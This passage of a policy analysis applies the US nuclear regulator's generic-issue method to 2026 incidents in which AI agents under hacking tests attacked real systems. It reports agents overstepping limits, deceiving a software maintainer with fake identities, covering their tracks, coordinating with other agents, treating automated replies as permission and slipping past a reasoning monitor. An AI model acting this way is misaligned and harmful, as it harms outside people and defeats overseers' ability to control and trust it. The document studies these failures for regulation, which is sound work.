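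The Associated Press gave a different reason in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linking the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The two explanations are compatible, since a new escape is more alarming after several earlier ones, but they suggest different tests for restarting. Repairing the internet filter would deal with the September event but would leave open why agents keep going beyond their tasks, as they did when they probed the government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders would find that hard to check because it depends on the company's confidence instead of a stated test result.

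Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is the strongest evidence that a developer's own assessment can stop a product, because the company dropped the release before the public had used the model.

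The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the report about its predecessor, GPT-6.1. The fault may have been easy to correct, or the newer model may already have been in development, so the short gap isn't evidence of a careless review. It would be more useful to compare both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. If GPT-6.2 stayed within its limits on those tests and on new ones of the same kind, the case for releasing it would be much stronger than the date alone suggests.

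### Should developers decide for themselves?

Developers' best argument for reassessing their own models is speed. OpenAI could stop a training run as soon as it understood what an agent had done, whereas the NRC allows 9 to 18 months just to screen a proposed issue. Developers also have the logs, the computing environments and the engineers who built the model. An outside body would have to ask for all of these before forming an opinion, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

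Regulators may also have too few staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended in July 2025 that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, which would mean 10 to 30 scheduled updates a year if each company had one leading model. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. If regulators had to approve every reassessment, a backlog could delay safety improvements as well as other changes.

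The pauses of 2026 also show that companies will sometimes act against their immediate commercial interest. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an outside order. A company that expects punishment for every problem it finds may search less thoroughly, so letting it correct problems itself has some value.

Competition is the first reason to have someone outside the company make the decision. A developer that pauses bears all the losses, while much of the benefit goes to the public and some goes to its rivals. Anthropic's 2026 policy explicitly ties a pause to the company's lead. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These clauses are understandable for a single company, but if every developer has one, the least careful developer influences everyone's standard. A rule that applied to all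 developers would remove this competitive reason to continue.

Some developers have come close to accepting this. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could answer the complaint that outsiders know too little and arrive too late. Their ability to prevent a premature restart depends on whether they can do more than give advice.

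Outside evaluators also have different incentives. One with no product deadline might have acted sooner on the early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, but government agencies can overlook warnings too, as happened with the near misses at Reagan airport.

Speed matters much more for stopping than for restarting. A developer should be able to halt a run or withdraw a model immediately, without permission. Restarting after a serious incident is less urgent, and that is when commercial pressure is greatest. An outside decision would delay the restart by days or weeks if the reviewer already had access to the company's systems and a deadline. Requiring an outside decision for every routine update would be excessive, and the EU's Code already lets developers reuse the parts of an assessment that still hold.

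## Applying the nuclear method to an AI safety issue

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had attacked real computer systems while taking tests of their hacking skills. The tests were meant to use only simulated targets, and nobody had authorised the attacks. This issue is a fair trial of the NRC's method because it affects several organisations, and one of them published enough figures to estimate how often such attacks happen.

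### A problem at several companies

The NRC would want to know whether the problem is generic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the break-ins by Claude models at three organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google among the developers that have disclosed rogue or unwanted behaviour by agents, a broader category than attacks during tests.

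The immediate causes differed. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability. Anthropic and the firm that built its tests had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the machines were online even though the prompt told Claude they were not. In both cases, agents kept pursuing their task on systems unrelated to the test.

### The UK institute's tests on the live internet

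The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a case of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had disabled the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

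In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

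AISI's security team noticed the problem because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents had been taking such actions since 25 July, and no system was monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models. It acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The judgement may well have been right for the older models, so the assessment looks more outdated than bad. The study condition that changed was the models' capability, and nothing obliged anyone to check it.

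### The seven criteria

The NRC checks for immediate danger before it screens an issue. AISI and Anthropic had each halted their cybersecurity tests on the day they found a problem, so the urgent question was whether people could keep using the same models. In September, Anthropic argued that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also tested its safeguards against the three July cases and found that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all of them, while those in the automatic mode of its coding product would have blocked two.

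That comes close to a justification for ongoing operation. Its weak point is that it depends on safeguards that customers and testers sometimes switch off.

The next step is screening. In the table, developers and testing organisations take the place of licence holders, because AI has no licences of this kind.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Affects public safety or national security | Pass | Agents took credentials and reached customer data at real companies, although there were no known injuries |
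| 2. Applies to at least two licence holders | Pass | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported cases |
| 3. No other program deals with it | In doubt | EU and California rules cover some incidents at each developer, but no body handles the shared problem |
| 4. A new rule or guidance could resolve it | Pass | A rule could require sealed networks, live monitoring and a clear statement of which systems are in scope |
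| 5. Someone can determine the risk without long research | Fail | Nobody can yet say how often agents would do this under other conditions |
| 6. Well defined, discrete and technical | In doubt | "Without permission" covers escapes, wiring mistakes and misuse of access that the tester allowed |
| 7. May require action by licence holders | Pass | Developers and testers would have to change how they run tests |

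The first criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because the NRC accepts qualitative factors when an issue does not suit a numerical risk assessment. The fifth is the obstacle, since building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is, according to Anthropic, an open research problem. A panel that read that criterion as strictly as the NRC did for electrical arc faults would remove the issue from the program.

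Splitting the issue would help. One narrower issue is whether an agent under test can reach outside systems, and whether anyone would notice in time. Engineers can answer that for each test environment by checking its connections and alarms, so it would probably pass the fifth and sixth criteria. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

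The other question, why models behave this way, belongs in research. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. Six weeks later it concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Experiments have also produced different results on what makes Mythos 5 stop. When Anthropic replayed an incident in which the model had published a malicious software package, unambiguous evidence that the internet was real made the model stop. The Indian Express reports that in AISI's replays of the GitHub attack, telling the model that its target was a real person unrelated to the test did not lower the attack rate.

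A regulator that splits an issue may close the easy half and forget the other, as the NRC's directive would allow. An AI regulator that split the issue should therefore make someone responsible for the research question and set a date for them to report back.

### Why 8 percent is not the risk in normal use

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs:

10 / 122 ≈ 0.082, or about 8 percent per run

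The true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The rate also varied widely between models. Of the 10 runs, 9 were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21 percent) and 1 was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). There were no cases in the 44 runs with the other five models. AISI would have obtained a quite different average from another mix of models.

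Several conditions made an attack more likely than in ordinary customer use. The agents' job was to hack something, their classifiers were off, and nobody had told them to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says such tasks probably push models towards more transgressive methods, but some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

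Anthropic's figures show how much the setting matters. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six involved a break-in, or one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only successful intrusions and many of its runs may have had no working connection. When Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, it found seven such runs, or one in 69 million.

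None of these is the rate for normal use. If unsanctioned actions were 10,000 times rarer in ordinary tasks than in AISI's tests, a billion ordinary tasks would still produce about 8,200 of them. But nobody has measured that factor, and it could as easily be 100 or 10 million.

The 8 percent figure is more useful for the narrower question because it describes tests run with internet access and with the safeguards turned off, which are the tests a containment rule would govern.

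### Trying the ranking formula

The NRC's formula divides the cost of a fix by the harm it would avoid, so it needs a unit of harm. The NRC uses person-rem, a measure of collective radiation dose, which has no counterpart here. One could count compromised systems, people affected or days of disruption, but a day's disruption does far more harm at a hospital than at a hobbyist's website. The example below uses dollars lost by people and organisations outside the test. Dollars can cover repairs, downtime and stolen money, but they are a poor measure of a breach of privacy or the effect on a volunteer of being pressured by a set of invented people.

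Except for the 8.2 percent, all the inputs are illustrative:

- N = 10 organisations that run such tests.
- F = 82 unsanctioned runs a year at each, from 1,000 tests with an 8.2 percent rate, all of which the fix prevents.
- T = 1 year, because the models and the tests will soon change.
- D = the average loss to outsiders from one such run, which varies from $100 to $1 million.
- C = $20 million, or $2 million per organisation, for sealed networks and live monitoring.

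The fix prevents 10 × 82 × 1 = 820 unsanctioned runs. If each one costs outsiders $10,000 on average, the fix avoids $8.2 million of harm:

R = 20 / 8.2 ≈ $2.40 spent for each dollar of harm avoided

The ranks also need a threshold. Until 1993 an issue always ranked HIGH if it exceeded 50,000 person-rem across all affected reactors. The NRC later valued a person-rem at $2,000, which gives a threshold of $100 million in harm. Below that, a fix counts as cheap enough if it costs less than the harm it avoids.

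| Assumed average loss per run | Harm avoided | Share of $100 million threshold | Rank if the fix costs $20 million | Rank if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $82,000 | 0.08% | DROP | DROP |
| $1,000 | $820,000 | 0.8% | DROP | DROP |
| $10,000 | $8.2 million | 8% | LOW | MEDIUM |
| $100,000 | $82 million | 82% | HIGH | HIGH |
| $1 million | $820 million | 820% | HIGH | HIGH |

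Cutting the cost of the fix to a quarter changes one rank by one step, but raising the average loss from $1,000 to $100,000 moves the issue from DROP to HIGH, and the available evidence doesn't rule out either figure. AISI's ten runs did no known harm, but that is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all such runs did serious damage, ten runs would have about a 6 percent chance of doing none. Anthropic's incidents were worse. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company it had mistaken for its fictional target, and deleted records.

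The rank depends just as much on the frequency. At Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, the ten organisations would have fewer than one unsanctioned run a year between them, and the issue would rank DROP in every row. But when an issue affected some plants much more than others, the NRC ranked it by the plants where a fix was most worthwhile and urgent. If every test used a model like Mythos 5, with a rate of 21 percent, the $10,000 row would rise from LOW to HIGH, because the fix would then barely pay for itself.

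One NRC rule would favour the fix. When the agency calculated the cost of a modification, it subtracted the damage that the plant's owner could expect to avoid. Developers also lose money when a test goes wrong, because they have to halt other tests and investigate. Subtracting the losses they could expect to avoid could bring the net cost of the fix well below $20 million.

The NRC's rule that unusual uncertainty can justify a HIGH rank also applies here. If one run in four caused $1 million of damage, the average loss per run would be $250,000 and the total $205 million. Containing the tests should therefore rank HIGH under the uncertainty rule, since the formula's result depends almost entirely on an invented number.

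### Where the method breaks

AI safety has no agreed unit of harm, partly because the field is young. The NRC could multiply and compare doses because radiation scientists had spent decades relating them to cancer. No similar body of work relates a stolen password or a deceived software maintainer to a common measure of damage.

Incident data are scarce as well, and the known incidents are not a fair sample. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search also missed a January 2026 case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Nuclear analysts can estimate the risk of rare reactor accidents from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count, but nobody has comparable rates for the reasoning steps that lead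 an agent to attack.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 percent chance of attacking something on a given day. The expected number of attacks is 10, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, more than 30 attacks in a day would be extremely unlikely. If they all depend on one shared flaw that appears on 1 day in 100, there will usually be no attacks, but occasionally there will be 1,000. The formula gives both cases the same rank. Nuclear analysts allow for common causes of failure, but OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages, which a reactor's pumps don't do.

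People who want to misuse a model study its safeguards and try another method when one is blocked, whereas an earthquake doesn't change in response to a reinforced wall. The frequency of misuse measured before a new safeguard is introduced is therefore a poor guide to the frequency a year later. The NRC left sabotage out of its analysis of spent fuel pools, but an AI regulator could hardly leave out misuse, which is a large part of the risk.

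Models can also create a version of this problem. Anthropic found that monitors designed to flag reckless behaviour from a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in AISI's later simulations, the model often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Requiring a model to check before acting can therefore give it a justification for going ahead.

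Finally, the NRC's process is too slow for AI. Its targets add up to roughly 7 to 14 years from proposal to inspection. Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project in July 2026, and by 9 September Anthropic had tested the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of a similar incident. The new model took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. An NRC panel that began work in July would still have been screening the issue when the figures it was using went out of date.

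A regulator also can't assume that an issue will disappear as developers retire old models, because newer models are not always safer. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

### What is easier with software

A reactor operator needs years to replace a storage rack, but AISI ended its whole evaluation within an hour. A developer can also withdraw a model, cut its access to tools or add a classifier for every customer at once. These steps do much less harm if the alarm proves false, because the developer can reverse them. A regulator can therefore accept weaker evidence for a temporary restriction than the NRC would want for a permanent change to a plant.

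Anthropic's other advantage is that it has logs to search, while the NRC has no comparable record of every valve in the country. Anthropic first searched its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by that search.

Developers can also rerun an incident from a chosen moment and change one thing. According to Kumari, Anthropic restarted the GitHub case from the same point in the transcript with four models. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 percent of replays, while the others did so in 0 to 13 percent. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, argued for years about whether fire would spread through a pool, partly because they couldn't repeat the event at full scale.

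A model may notice that it is in a replay, a problem AISI calls the main limitation of its simulations. Logs also cover only what passes through the developer's own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model elsewhere without keeping a record, and the company can't take the weights back.

### Proposals for filling the gaps

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) propose a substitute for one of the missing parts, the timetable. A developer would write a safety case and attach measurable indicators to its claims. Software would check the indicators against live data and flag claims that no longer hold, so people could review those parts without redoing the whole case. For example, a developer might claim that agents under test can't reach the internet, and use any outgoing connection as the indicator. Such a check would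 have flagged Anthropic's claim in January, but the claim stood until July.

The main objection is that indicators can only cover claims that somebody thought to write down. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so a safety case would probably have had no indicator for it. Cârlan and colleagues themselves stress that the original argument still has to be correct, especially for severe risks. If the indicators keep showing no problems, people could become less inclined to question that argument.

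In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) address the missing unit of harm by proposing that companies state how much risk is too much. A company could, for instance, limit how far a model may raise the likelihood of cybercrime that causes more than a given amount of damage. The $100 million in the worked example is invented, but under this proposal somebody would have to choose the figure and defend it. Koessler et al. think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose it.

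It can be difficult to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In the worked example, the same test results produced estimates from far below the threshold to eight times above it. Koessler and colleagues accept this difficulty. They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of attack, and relying mainly on those for now. That is sensible, but it would have missed part of the problem here. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were both good at hacking, yet one was seven times as likely as the other to attack outsiders in AISI's runs.

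The obvious remedy for scarce data is to collect more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a shared format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), so that authorities in different countries can compare and combine reports. It also runs a public monitor that gathers incidents from the news, but relying on press coverage has limits. The monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), written partly by AI, records three affected organisations and dates the incidents from April to July. The case from January came to light later.

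A fair criticism of incident counts is that they make the companies that search hardest look worst. Anthropic found its cases by searching voluntarily, while a company that never searched would have a clean record. A count is also hard to interpret without the number of runs and the test conditions. Readers can calculate a rate from AISI's report only because it includes both. A reporting rule should require developers to disclose this information too, and to report near misses such as the malicious code that the maintainer refused.

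*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is about how to respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It recommends that developers prepare their responses in advance: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning particular uses and, in the worst case, shutting the model down. Customers would agree to these measures beforehand. For agents that attack outside systems, a developer could cut internet access first and leave the rest of the product running. This would provide an option between full operation and shutdown, which the NRC's justification for ongoing operation lacks.

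The plan is hardest to use when it is most needed, because organisations such as hospitals and banks may have built the model into their work. Suddenly restricting it can then do harm of its own, and the developer loses revenue while its competitors carry on. Practising a restriction on a small share of customers would at least show who depends on the model before there is an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't work for models with published weights.

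### Is nuclear regulation the wrong model?

A critic could accept all these repairs and still reject the comparison. Nuclear regulation grew up around a few hundred similar reactors that change slowly, obey well-understood physics and fail unintentionally. Its numbers are meaningful because of those facts, and none of them hold for AI. A regulator who applies the same arithmetic to AI would get figures that look objective but are based only on the analyst's guesses. Companies would learn to argue about the guesses, and the firms with the largest legal departments would win those arguments.

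The NRC's record strengthens this case. Even with those advantages, the agency took years to close the pool issue, and its program now excludes questions that need long research, as nearly every important question about AI does. On this view, a regulator that copied the NRC would be slow to resolve small problems and would not address the large ones.

Much of this is right. The ranking formula failed in the worked example, and a process that takes years is too slow to govern products that change within months. Anyone who proposes using either for AI should have to explain how it would work.

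The critic's argument is about calculation and speed, but neither caused what happened at AISI. Its staff had accepted a risk for one generation of models and carried the decision over to the next. One written sentence, stating which models the decision covered and requiring a new review before anyone tested a stronger one, would have prompted them to raise the question in time. Neither writing that sentence nor publishing the reasons for a decision, as the NRC did in 1983, requires physics, a unit of harm or a panel.

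Even without an explicit ranking, developers already decide which problems deserve their engineers' time, and they guess at the harm when they do. The worked example could not establish how bad an unsanctioned attack is, but it did identify the average loss per run as the number most worth finding out, along with how the rate changes outside a test. An AI regulator could use the formula to identify what to measure, and wait for better data before using the ranks.
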